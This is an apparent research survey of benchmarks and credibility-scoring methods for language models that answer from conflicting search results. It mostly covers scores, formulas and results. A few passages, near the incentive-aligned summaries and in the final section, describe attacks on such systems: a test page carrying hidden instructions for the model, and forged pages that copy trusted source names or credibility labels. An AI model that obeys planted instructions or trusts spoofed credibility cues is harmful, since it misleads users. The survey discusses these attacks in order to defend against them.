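| Give several answers with their sources | The passages answer different readings of the question | "The largest airport by area is King Fahd International. The busiest by passengers is Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta." |
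| Report the dispute | Good sources disagree and nothing settles the matter | "Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the hot dog's sausage." |
| Abstain | The evidence is too weak to support any answer | "Two anonymous posts give different opening years for the bridge, and neither names a source." |

The right response depends on the quality of the sources as well as the type of conflict. If a national and a county register date a bridge to different years, the model should report both. If the register disagrees with one anonymous post, the model should give the register's year and perhaps mention the other. A model that notices only that the years differ can't tell these cases apart.

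*EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each conflict case by whether the responsible response is to answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain.

### Scoring the form of an answer

CONFLICTS, the set of 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues sorted by conflict type, has three separate scores:

- Answer recall is the share of responses that contain the correct answer. It applies to the 228 queries that have one.
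- Factual grounding is the share of factual sentences that the search results support.
- Expected behaviour is the share of responses that have the right form for the type of conflict.

A response that gives both April 4, 2017 and May 30, 2017 as the release date of the *Prison Break* season contains the correct answer, and a search result supports each of its sentences. It fails only on expected behaviour, because it presents the false date alongside the true one.

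With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 87% to 92% on answer recall and 90% to 99% on grounding, but only 59% to 68% on expected behaviour. Telling them the correct conflict type raised expected behaviour by 24 points on average and hardly changed answer recall. The table shows expected behaviour for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning.

| Conflict type | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies the conflict first | Model receives the correct type |
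|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Classifying the conflict first doubled the score on conflicting opinions, where models often gave only one side or strongly favoured one. Classifying first also slightly lowered the score when there was no conflict.

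The last row comes closest to testing source weighting, because the model has to reject an outdated or false page. The correct type shows that some page is out of date but not which one, and supplying it here added only six points, or about four of the 67 queries.

In the original 2025 tests on CONFLICTS, models correctly identified the type of conflict for only 53% to 65% of queries, though current models may well do better. CONFLICTS contains only five real cases of misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues have since built a version with planted misinformation.

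In CONFLICTS, the sources gave incompatible answers to 40% of the queries. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 25% for questions chosen to be unambiguous. The rate depends heavily on which questions researchers pick, so neither figure describes web search in general.

### Noticing a conflict and admitting it

*WikiContradict* (2024) collected more than 3,500 human judgements of answers from five models. All five had trouble conveying that two passages disagreed, especially when the contradiction took some reasoning to see.

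Models are now much better at detecting conflicts. Liu and colleagues combined existing datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. The task is to decide whether some documents support the claim while others contradict it. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 93.5% of the time. It caught 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in only 2% of the other cases.

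Writing an answer that acknowledges the conflict is harder. The researchers split each response into single claims and compared every claim with every document. If $D^+$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^-$ the set that contradict it, the claim's score is

$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

and the response's score is the average over its claims. A second score is simply the share of claims that have documents on both sides. Lower is better for both.

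On 100 contentious questions, between 51% and 54% of the claims written by GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-32B had documents for and against them. Two prompts that asked for balance lowered this share by one or two percentage points for the GPT models, but the more insistent prompt raised it for Qwen.

This measure ignores source quality. Suppose a model answers that a bridge opened in 1932, which the register supports and two blogs contradict. The claim scores 2/3. If the model instead writes that the register gives 1932 and the blogs give 1934, the score falls to 0, because every document supports part of the sentence and that counts as support. A lower score is better, so the model does better by mentioning the blogs, however unreliable they are. That is reasonable for contentious questions, but it penalises a model for correctly ignoring misinformation.

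### Several true answers and a false one

RAMDocs combines ambiguity, misinformation and irrelevant text in the same question. Wang and colleagues started from a dataset of questions about different things that share a name, such as the two Michael Jordans, and built 500 cases as follows:

1. They picked one to three true answers for each question.
2. For each answer, they searched the web and kept one to three passages of up to 100 words that contained it.
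3. They added up to two false passages, each made by replacing the true answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one.
4. They added up to two passages that were irrelevant or of low quality.

The average question has 2.2 true answers and 5.5 passages, of which 3.8 support a true answer. A response counts as correct only if it contains every true answer and no false one.

Llama 3.3 70B had the best score in the original tests, 34.4%, using a method in which copies of the model debate the passages. When the models instead read all the passages together, Llama scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%. Without documents, they scored between 2.5% and 5.8%.

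The strict rule explains part of these low scores, because a response with two of three true answers scores zero. On F1, which gives partial credit, Llama reached about 69% after one round of debate. Combining the problems also makes the task harder. Llama with debate scored 58.2% on a dataset that tests only ambiguity and 43.1% on one that tests only misinformation.

RAMDocs tests whether a model can reject a false passage, but gives it little basis for doing so. Each false passage is a real one with a detail swapped, so its style doesn't reveal the change. The model can only compare it with the other passages or with its own memory. If there are two false passages and one true one, a model that reasons sensibly from the passages alone may answer incorrectly. On 200 questions with two true answers, raising the number of false passages to three cut Llama's score by 46% when it read all the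 passages together.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses RAMDocs for a different task. Newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to find and remove the conflicting passages. Models that judged the whole set directly tended to remove too much.

### Credible and unreliable news outlets

CONFACT tests more directly which sources a model believes. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had ruled true or false into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 questions, and human annotators also saw a conflict in 287 of those.

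One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search returned a BBC page and a page from Iran's Mehr News Agency that contradicts it. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, lists Mehr as untrustworthy.

The correct answer to each question is the fact-checkers' verdict, which is No for 486 of the 611 questions. A program that always answered No would be right 80% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Macro-F1 is more useful because it scores the Yes and No questions separately and averages the two results. The table compares the program that always answers No with an open model from Mistral.

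| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer No | 79.5% | 44.3% |
| Answer from each passage separately, then take a majority vote | 79.5% | 45.8% |
| Reason step by step | 75.5% | 71.5% |
| Reason step by step, with background on each outlet | 76.9% | 73.9% |

The majority vote did hardly better than always answering No, which suggests that it answered No almost every time.

Background on the outlets helped only slightly. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point gain in F1 for Llama 3.1, but in their detailed results its best score on the 611 questions is 68.5% without background and 69.3% with it. The effect also depended on how the background was used. When Llama answered directly, attaching the background to each passage raised its F1 from 66.1% to 68.0%, while removing low-rated outlets left it at 66.3%. Credible outlets don't always have the passage relevant to the claim,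 and ranking passages by credibility lowered F1 to 62.8%.

People found the task hard too. Four language researchers each judged ten claims in each of three conditions. They often answered "unsure", and were right about half the time with or without the background. The main tests used models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral families, which are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

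### Questions chosen because models fail

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which a search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Each question has one short answer, supported by at least one web page. The hardest set, Seal-0, contains the 111 questions that GPT-4.1 and several other models failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. The larger Seal-Hard has 254 questions, including those 111.

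GPT-4.1's score of 0% on Seal-0 therefore follows from how the researchers chose the questions. Scores of later models are more informative:

| Model | Seal-0 score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14.4% | Pham and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | Pham and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | Wizwand, February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4% | Wizwand, February 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.4% | LLM Stats |

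Wizwand's *Agent Capability Evaluation on SEAL 0* and LLM Stats' *Seal-0* are public leaderboards. A third, AnotherWrapper, still ranked Kimi K2.5 first on August 20, 2026. LLM Stats lists only six models, so the best current agents could well score higher. GPT-5's two scores also show how much results can vary between test setups. With 111 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the top few models are effectively tied.

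On a sample of 50 Seal-Hard questions, five researchers with Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. The model o3 scored 28.0%. GPT-5 later scored 63.8% on the full set.

A model can get a SealQA question wrong without trusting the wrong source. When Pham and colleagues gave models only the pages that supported the right answer, o3-mini answered 56.7% of the Seal-Hard questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 48.0%. Nearly three-quarters of the questions require advanced reasoning, such as counting items or reading a chart. With search, o3 did slightly better on questions with conflicting results (34.7%) than on those with unhelpful ones (30.0%).

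Search results can still lower a model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% on Seal-Hard from memory and 11.0% with Google results in its input. Its score fell most on older questions and on questions whose answers never change, which it was more likely to answer correctly from memory.

### Grading independence and judgement separately

A correct answer can also rest on poor evidence. The October 2026 benchmark in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, named CSEG-Bench, is about how an answer uses its sources and not whether it is true. A grader reads the question, the search results and the answer with its citations, and makes up to six checks:

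1. The main claim cites a relevant document that exists.
2. At least two cited sources support the claim.
3. Those sources go back to at least two independent origins.
4. The answer recognises any conflict among the sources.
5. If the sources agree, the answer claims neither more nor less than they support. If they conflict, it attributes each side to its source.
6. If they conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, recency and internal consistency.

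The grade is the number of the first failed check, or 7 if the answer passes them all. In one example, four answers correctly give the year 1945 and would all get full marks if graded only on correctness. The first cites two independent sources, the second cites three copies of the same report, the third ignores a contradictory page, and the fourth cites a contradictory page as support.

The researchers first graded 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, that had already passed an automatic test of correctness. Of these, 85 passed every check. Another 85 failed the third check because the cited pages had too few independent origins, and 32 failed to acknowledge a conflict.

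Few natural answers reach the later checks, so the researchers kept real questions and search results, added documents where necessary, and rewrote the answers to pass or to fail at a chosen point. Three strong models and human experts reviewed the results, which left 1,160 cases. Of these, 309 reach the sixth check, so CSEG-Bench tests the weighing of conflicting sources far more often than CONFLICTS does.

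The published scores measure how well models grade answers based on conflicting documents. The best model, GLM-5.3-Flash, gave the right grade in 86.6% of cases, while the median for the 22 untrained configurations was 52%. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 83.9% after training on similar cases. More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy, as when GPT-OSS-20B fell from 53% at medium effort to 42% at high effort.

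Using the small trained grader as a reward raised the average grade of another Qwen model's answers from 2.8 to 4.2, but only 10% of the answers then passed every check. A low grade can also result from the pages available on the web rather than from the model. For example, if every page about a bridge copies the same register, no truthful answer can pass the third check.

### Detecting conflict or weighing sources

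The last column of the table separates the two abilities.

| Benchmark | Size | What counts as correct | Leading score | Does it test source weighting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | 458 queries | The response has the right form for the conflict | 76.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly detection, with 67 queries that require rejecting a source |
| ConflictBench | 2,293 claims | The model detects documents on both sides | 93.5%, Gemini 3.5 Flash | No, only detection |
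| RAMDocs | 500 questions | The response has all true answers and no false one | 34.4%, Llama 3.3 70B with debate | In part, but false passages look like true ones |
| CONFACT | 611 questions | The verdict matches the fact-checkers' | 73.9% macro-F1, Mistral | Yes, between news outlets |
| SealQA (Seal-0) | 111 questions | The response gives the one accepted answer | 57.4%, Kimi K2.5 | In part, mixed with searching and reasoning |
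| CSEG-Bench | 1,160 answers | The grader finds the first flaw | 86.6%, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes, separately from source independence |

(The CONFLICTS score is for a model that had to work out the conflict type itself.)

Even CONFACT is only an indirect test of how models weigh sources, because a model can get the verdict right for reasons unrelated to the outlets. The swap test by Zhang, Jiang and Lu isolates the effect of a source's track record better, but most of its scenarios have no correct answer.

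### One accepted answer for a disputed question

Benchmarks are easiest to score when each question has one answer, so researchers often leave out unsettled disputes. One of the two fact-checking datasets behind CONFACT has a category for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but Ge and colleagues excluded those and kept only claims that fact-checkers had clearly supported or refuted. CONFACT therefore tests conflicts in which one side is known to be wrong, and can't show whether a model would recognise an open dispute.

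None of CONFLICTS, RAMDocs, CONFACT and SealQA gives credit for abstaining. In CONFACT, an unsure model scores better by guessing No than by abstaining. The benchmarks also don't require models to give a probability, although a model that is 55% sure of an answer has weighed the evidence differently from one that is 95% sure.

The accepted answers can be wrong. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the apparent errors on ConflictBench, about a third of the total, and traced 28 to faulty labels, some of them outdated. If the rest are similar, the true error rate is nearer 3% than 6.5%, which leaves little room to distinguish between good models. SealQA handles outdated answers better because its researchers plan to review each answer on a set date.

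### Credibility labels from rating services

CONFACT's information about outlets comes mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check. The service marked only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the human annotators rated 69.8% of those as trustworthy. The service rates whole outlets, so its label can't show that a generally careful newspaper got one story wrong.

Raters can also mean different things by credibility. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave the Bluegrass Institute, an American think tank, a low rating because of its clear ideology. Media Bias/Fact Check rates it highly. A biased organisation can still get its facts right, so the two ratings may not disagree about accuracy. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a related problem in earlier experiments,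 which treated source quality as all or nothing.

Errors in CONFACT's ratings make the background less useful but don't affect the answer key, because the correct answers come from fact-checkers. In CSEG-Bench, however, each document comes with an authority level and the sixth check depends on authority, so a wrong level could lead to a wrong grade in the key.

### Language models as graders

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to score responses. This works well for short factual answers. On 100 SealQA responses, GPT-4o mini agreed with human graders 98% of the time.

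Judging the form of an answer is harder. The grader for CONFLICTS, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human judgements on 89 of 100 responses. If it is equally accurate on good and bad responses, a perfect model would score only about 89%. The best model scored about the same when given the correct conflict type, so its 11-point shortfall may be mostly grading error. That model was also a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a grader may give higher scores to answers in its own style.

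False sources seem to be especially hard to grade. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models judged whether cited pages were relevant and whether they supported the claims. They disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 of them about relevance. Disagreements about relevance were most common when a page was on topic but factually wrong, and false pages in these benchmarks are usually on topic.

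Graders can respond to layout as well. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that adds annotations to its answers. When the researchers removed the annotations, the share of answers that a model judged correct fell by 2.2% to 2.5%. This drop is small, but competing methods often differ by a few points.

### Answers the model already remembers

A model that has memorized the right answer can pick the right document without weighing any sources. GPT-5 answered 37.8% of the Seal-Hard questions without searching. Fact-checkers had already ruled on every claim in CONFACT, so the verdicts may have been in a model's training data. Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time. Pham and colleagues warn that later models may have trained on SealQA or could find its answers online. They add in their conference slides that the developers of Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have used the benchmark.

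Running the same questions without documents shows how much a model remembers. On RAMDocs, the scores of 2.5% to 5.8% without documents suggest that models can answer few of the questions from memory, though a model that can't list every true answer may still remember enough to reject a false one.

*Synthetic Web* and *DRNOISE* use invented facts, which models can't answer from memory, but this also prevents models from using what they know about real publishers, which is part of weighing sources well. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) instead tests whether a system still reports claims that its documents support but its memory contradicts. A system that passes is following its documents, but perhaps too readily, because a false page can also contradict a correct memory.

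## Giving the model a credibility score for each document

A model can identify the better source and still not follow it. Some researchers therefore calculate a credibility score outside the model and attach it to each document or source. The score can be added to the text as a label, used to change how the model processes a passage, or used as a weight in a vote.

### Labels in the text

The simplest method is to write the score in front of each passage. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tried this with the labels high, medium and low. In their tests, the label came from

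$$C = \min\bigl(\max(R - \lfloor T/h \rfloor,\; 1),\; S\bigr)$$

where $R$ is how well the document matches the question, $S$ is the reliability of its source (both from 1 to 3), $T$ is the document's age, and $h$ is how long news on that question stays current. If $h$ is one month, a well-matched article from a reliable newspaper starts at 3 and falls to 1 after two months. A document gets a high label only if it is relevant, recent and from a reliable source. An accurate article that matches the question poorly therefore looks no more credible than a fake one.

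The models Pan and colleagues tried made little use of the labels, so the researchers trained some to do so:

1. They took questions with known answers and had a retrieval program label each passage by how well it matched the question.
2. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account.
3. They trained smaller models to write these explanations from the question and the labelled passages alone.

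One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with four options. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

| Model | No labels | Labels without training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 17.9 | 21.3 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 20.4 | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4 | 31.5 | 61.3 |

The training labels had measured only relevance, so some of what the models learned carried over to source reliability. But not all of the gain came from the labels. LLaMA-2-7B scored 32.9% after training on the same questions without labels or explanations, and 38.3% when the test then included labels. Although every fake article had a low label, the best model still got almost four in ten questions wrong. These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, since current models may follow such labels without special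 training.

### Less attention to low-scoring passages

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, put the score inside the model instead. A language model contains many attention heads, components that control how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. Each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier text. CrAM multiplies the weight on each passage by a rescaled credibility score,

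$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

and then adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The question itself keeps a score of 1.

Suppose an attention head puts 0.2 of its weight on the question, 0.4 on a bridge register and 0.4 on a blog, and the register has the higher credibility score. The blog's weight falls to 0 and the register's rises to 0.67. The result is the same whether the scores are 9 and 1 or 9 and 8, because the formula always reduces the lowest-scoring passage's weight to zero. The adjusted heads therefore give no weight to a source that scores only slightly lower, although the other heads can still use it.

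To choose which heads to adjust, Deng and colleagues measured how much each one contributed to wrong answers:

1. They gave the model a question with several true passages and one false one, and recorded the probability $P_0$ of the false answer.
2. They made a single head ignore the false passage and recorded the new probability, $P_1$.
3. They averaged the difference, $P_0 - P_1$, over 100 questions and ranked the heads by it.
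4. They used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to adjust.

Most attention heads made almost no difference, but choosing which ones to adjust still mattered. Adjusting all 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 36.9% to 22.4%.

The next table compares CrAM with simpler ways of using the same scores. Llama3-8B received four Wikipedia passages and one false passage for each question in Natural Questions. Without any scores, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly.

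| How the scores were used | Perfect scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the text | 29.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-scoring passages removed | 33.1% | 26.6% |
| CrAM | 36.9% | 30.7% |

(With perfect scores, removal leaves only the four Wikipedia passages, so 33.1% is the model's accuracy on those.)

CrAM seems to do better than having no false passage at all. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because some false passages named the right answer to deny it, for instance by stating that Einstein and not Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. On a second dataset, CrAM with perfect scores only matched the result without a false passage, 64.4% against 64.3%. Its advantage over removing passages is therefore clearest when the scores contain mistakes. CrAM also needs access to the model's internals, so developers who reach a model through a company's service can't use it.

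### Weighted voting between sources

A third approach is to have the model answer from each source separately and then count the answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, called their version RA-RAG. It first estimates how reliable each source is with a truth-discovery loop. The model answers a set of test questions from each source's documents alone, or replies that it doesn't know. For each question, the answer with the most total weight wins. A source's reliability $\hat{w}_i$ is the share of its answers that won, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer, and its weight in the next round is

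$$v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$$

where $N$ is the number of sources.

In RA-RAG, $N$ is the largest possible number of different answers. A source that is right one time in $N$ does no better than guessing among them, so its weight is zero.

When a user asks a question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source until four have given an answer. Software discards answers that the source's documents don't support and groups those that mean the same thing. The final answer is

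$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_u \sum_i v_i\, \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = u)$$

which is the answer $u$ with the highest total weight.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Three of the six sources don't know. The others vote as follows:

| Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight (6 × reliability − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |
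| November 2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

A plain majority vote gives November 2018, which is wrong. The weighted vote gives November 2017 by 4.34 to 1.48.

Adding irrelevant sources can change which answer wins, though, because the weights depend on the total number of sources, $N$. Suppose the bridge register has a reliability of 0.9 and the two blogs have 0.6 each. With only these three sources, the register narrowly wins, with a weight of 1.7 against the blogs' combined 1.6. Adding seven sources that contain nothing about the bridge raises the register's weight to 8 and the blogs' combined weight to 10, so the blogs win. Hwang and colleagues note that $N$ can be limited when there are many sources. Setting it to the number of plausible answers would make more sense, and with two possible years the register wins by 0.8 to 0.4.

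The test of RA-RAG used nine invented sources, some of which were right 90% of the time and the rest 10%. The table shows accuracy for Llama3-8B on Natural Questions. Each source covered only 60% of the questions, which partly explains why even the best results are well below 90%.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | All documents in one pool | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote with true reliabilities |
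|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The estimates still worked even though seven of the nine sources were mostly wrong, because each source's false answers were drawn at random from nine possibilities and so the unreliable sources seldom agreed with each other. If seven sites copied one false story, this method would rate them as reliable, for the same reason that copying caused errors in TruthFinder.

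A model that reads each source separately can stop after four answers, which avoids most of the calls. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini needed about nine calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Separating reading from the final calculation

Wu proposes a more general version in *Split the Labor*, from August 2026. A model reads each source and fills in four fields: the answer it supports, a reliability category, the reason for that answer, and where it came from. A fixed formula then combines these records:

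$$\operatorname{logit} p = \operatorname{logit} \pi + \sum_j \kappa_j \sum_{i \in B_j} \ell_i, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{1}{1+\rho\,(|B_j|-1)}$$

Here logit means log-odds, $\pi$ is the probability before reading anything, and $\ell_i$ is the amount source $i$ adds or subtracts under the log-odds rule. Each group $B_j$ contains sources with a shared origin, and $\kappa_j$ applies the earlier discount for correlated reports, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them.

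The reliability category depends on things software can check, such as whether the document is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason based on its text. It doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, which Wu considers poorly calibrated. A developer would then measure how often each category supports true and false answers. This separation also lets the system abstain when the total is too low, and lets a developer correct a weight without making the model reread everything.

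Wu never tested the formula. The working system uses weights of 0, 0.3 and 1 that someone set by hand, and it gives an answer only if that answer's total reaches 1. The test used 33 cases from private company records, and the model had to identify why each case had ended as it did. When the model read each document separately, with some context from earlier ones, 82.4% of the reasons it gave were correct, compared with 64.5% when it read everything at once. But it found only 45.9% of the true reasons, compared with 60.7%. Adding the most common reason as a fallback brought the average score to 0.614, the same as for reading everything at once. With so few cases, even the gain in precision could be partly chance.

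Reading documents separately is a particular problem when they contradict each other. A model that processes one passage at a time can't detect that two passages describe different bridges with the same name unless its record of each passage identifies the bridge.

### Scores that reward informative agreement

A search system's scores also affect what people publish. If a page gains readers by appearing in an AI summary, its owner has a reason to write whatever gets it included. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed a score intended to make accuracy the best strategy:

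1. Software splits the retrieved pages into two random groups.
2. A model summarises each group and breaks the summary into single claims.
3. The model checks whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claims from the other group, so no page can influence the claims used to judge it.
4. Software scores every page by its agreement with the others, removes those below a threshold, and has the model write the answer from the rest.

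For page $i$, another page $j$ and claim $k$, the score is

$$\sigma_{ikj} = S(r_{ik}, r_{jk}) - S(r_{i\ell}, r_{jm})$$

where $r$ is a page's position on a claim and $S$ is 1 if two positions match and 0 otherwise. The first term measures agreement about the same claim. The second compares the pages' positions on two different claims, $\ell$ and $m$, which shows how often they would match by habit alone. A page's final score is the average over all claims and all other pages.

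Suppose 70% of the claims are true. Two pages that are right about every claim agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 58% of the time on unrelated ones, so their score is the difference, 0.42. A page that contradicts every claim agrees with an accurate page 30% of the time in both comparisons, so it scores 0. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a page's expected score is highest when its author honestly reports what they found.

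Each test question came with four reliable pages, one correct but very short page, and two false pages, one of which contained hidden instructions for the model. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers was 25.1% with an ordinary summary, 38.6% when keeping only claims that most pages supported, and 72.3% with the full method. The full method cost about seven cents per question with a small Gemini model.

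A weakness of the test is that the four reliable pages were all paraphrases of one reference answer, which makes them copies rather than independent reports. The proof depends on pages making their errors independently, but the score doesn't distinguish pages that agree because they are accurate from pages that agree because they were copied from the same source. Jiang and colleagues also added four pages that contradicted every claim, and these scored close to zero. Four pages that paraphrased the same false story would be a harder test, and they could well score as highly as the four true ones did.

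### Debate without scores

MADAM-RAG, the debate method that Wang and colleagues tested on RAMDocs, also has the model read each document separately but doesn't weight them. A different copy of the model reads each document and proposes an answer. Another copy summarises the proposals and explains which seem valid. The copies that read the documents then see this summary and can change their answers. The debate ends when no answers change, or after three rounds.

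Debate suits questions with several right answers, because the model still considers an answer that only one document supports. It also helps with misinformation. On a dataset of documents with planted errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 38.5% with debate and 21.0% when it read all the documents together. However, it scored 31.0% with no documents, so most of the improvement came from undoing the harm the documents had caused.

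Debate filters out a false page only if the page's claim looks weak beside the others or conflicts with what the model learned in training. Each document gets one participant, so three pages that give 1934 have three participants and the register has one. Adding false documents lowered the scores of debate and the other methods, but debate still scored higher than the others.

### Where the scores come from

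Most of these experiments assume that good credibility scores already exist. Rating services are the obvious place to get them for news outlets, but they can miss most of the misleading outlets, as they did in CONFACT. Hwang and colleagues add that reputation doesn't help with obscure sources and may not match accuracy.

Past accuracy is better evidence, but someone has to check the past claims. Hwang and colleagues tried to automate the checking by having GPT-4o-mini compare claims with Google News results. They compared the resulting estimates with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact for two politicians, and with their own manual checks for an account on X.

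| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| News account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates put the three in the right order and are fairly close. But the politicians' claims were widely discussed, and the news results may have included the fact-checkers' own articles. A travel blog's dates for minor bridges would be much harder to check this way. PolitiFact also selects claims that need checking, so 16.5% isn't how often Politician A is right in general.

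A score can also come from the documents alone, without human ratings. *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how similar its meaning is to that of the others. This works only if the accurate documents resemble each other more than the false ones do, so copies of a false document can make it seem credible.

The easiest way to score documents is to ask a model. *ConflictRAG* has a model rate each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. A formula then gives more weight to the criteria that vary most between the documents. On 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the same source as human judges 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the model chose a source directly and 53.4% for random choice. The formula's advantage is small, and its logic is questionable because a criterion can vary a lot between documents without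 having anything to do with which one is right.

Credibility ratings from models and from rating services aren't fully independent evidence. Many of the services' ratings are public, so a model may have learned them in training, and agreement between the two would then be partly copying. Models may also respond to how a page is written, which is much easier to fake than a record of accuracy. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from three models with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found patterns in the language that the models associated with credibility.

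### When the scores are wrong

Two of the experiments show how much imperfect scores reduce performance. Pan and colleagues replaced their retrieval program's labels with perfect ones that marked the passages containing the evidence. The average accuracy of their trained LLaMA-2-7B rose from 46.6% to 61.0% across three datasets, and from 34.0% to 62.6% on the dataset with the most irrelevant passages. These perfect labels nearly point to the answer, so the comparison shows the most that better labels could achieve. In the CrAM experiments, Llama3-8B did 6.2 points worse on Natural Questions and 2.2 points worse on the other dataset with GPT-3.5's scores than with perfect ones.

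Removing low-scoring documents can discard good evidence, and in tests by Pan and colleagues it helped on some questions and hurt on others. On questions about changing news, Mistral-7B without special training scored 67.9% with labels and 80.0% when software removed the low-scoring documents, many of which were outdated. On the fake-news questions, removal lowered its score from 31.5% to 22.3%. One likely reason is that some genuine articles matched the question poorly, received a low label and were removed along with the fakes.

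Errors at the top of the scale matter most in a log-odds calculation. With only two possible years, six independent blogs were enough to outweigh the register at its true reliability of 0.9. If someone scored the register at 0.99, it would take twelve blogs. Capping the highest score would limit the effect of such errors. Models may also be unable to use fine distinctions. When Pan and colleagues replaced their three labels with a scale from 0 to 9, untrained models did worse in 12 of 16 comparisons.

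### When a reliable source errs or an unknown one is right

Even correct scores will sometimes favour the wrong document. A register that is right 90% of the time is wrong more than one time in ten when other sources contradict it. If both independent blogs give the other year, the register is wrong one time in five. Following it is still the best choice, but an answer that states the year without mentioning the disagreement sounds far more certain than the evidence allows.

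A source's reliability can also change suddenly. Hwang and colleagues point out that someone could hack a trusted account and publish many false claims. RA-RAG calculates its scores in advance, so the account would keep its high weight until the next update.

For a source with no track record, a neutral estimate of reliability is 0.5, which gives the source no weight when there are two possible answers. RA-RAG may never read it, because the system stops once it has answers from four better-rated sources. But if the unknown source is the only one with an answer, RA-RAG chooses that answer however low its weight, because it sets no minimum for an answer's total weight. The threshold in *Split the Labor* would let the system abstain in this case.

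Jiang and colleagues' method penalizes unusual pages less in one respect, because a page doesn't lose points for information that the others don't mention. It does lose points for contradicting them, even when it is right, but its average may still be high enough for the method to keep it if it agrees with them on most other claims.

These scores all rate whole sources, so they can't reflect strong evidence on a weak site, such as a blog's scan of the opening-day newspaper. A developer could start with the source's score and adjust it for what the passage contains.

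### When a false page imitates a trusted one

A source's credibility score protects a model only if the page being scored actually comes from that source. In the tests of RA-RAG, the researchers assigned every document to its source themselves, so no page could carry a false source. On the web, software that identifies sources by their displayed names could give a forged page the weight of the real newspaper it names. Matching the full web address against a list is safer, although a trusted address may also host pages that anyone can write.

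A forger could also imitate labels that appear in the text. Pan and colleagues put the words "High credibility of text" in front of a passage, and if a forged page contained the same words, the model might read them as a second label. Software could remove such phrases before adding the real label. CrAM and weighted voting avoid this problem because neither puts the score in the text.

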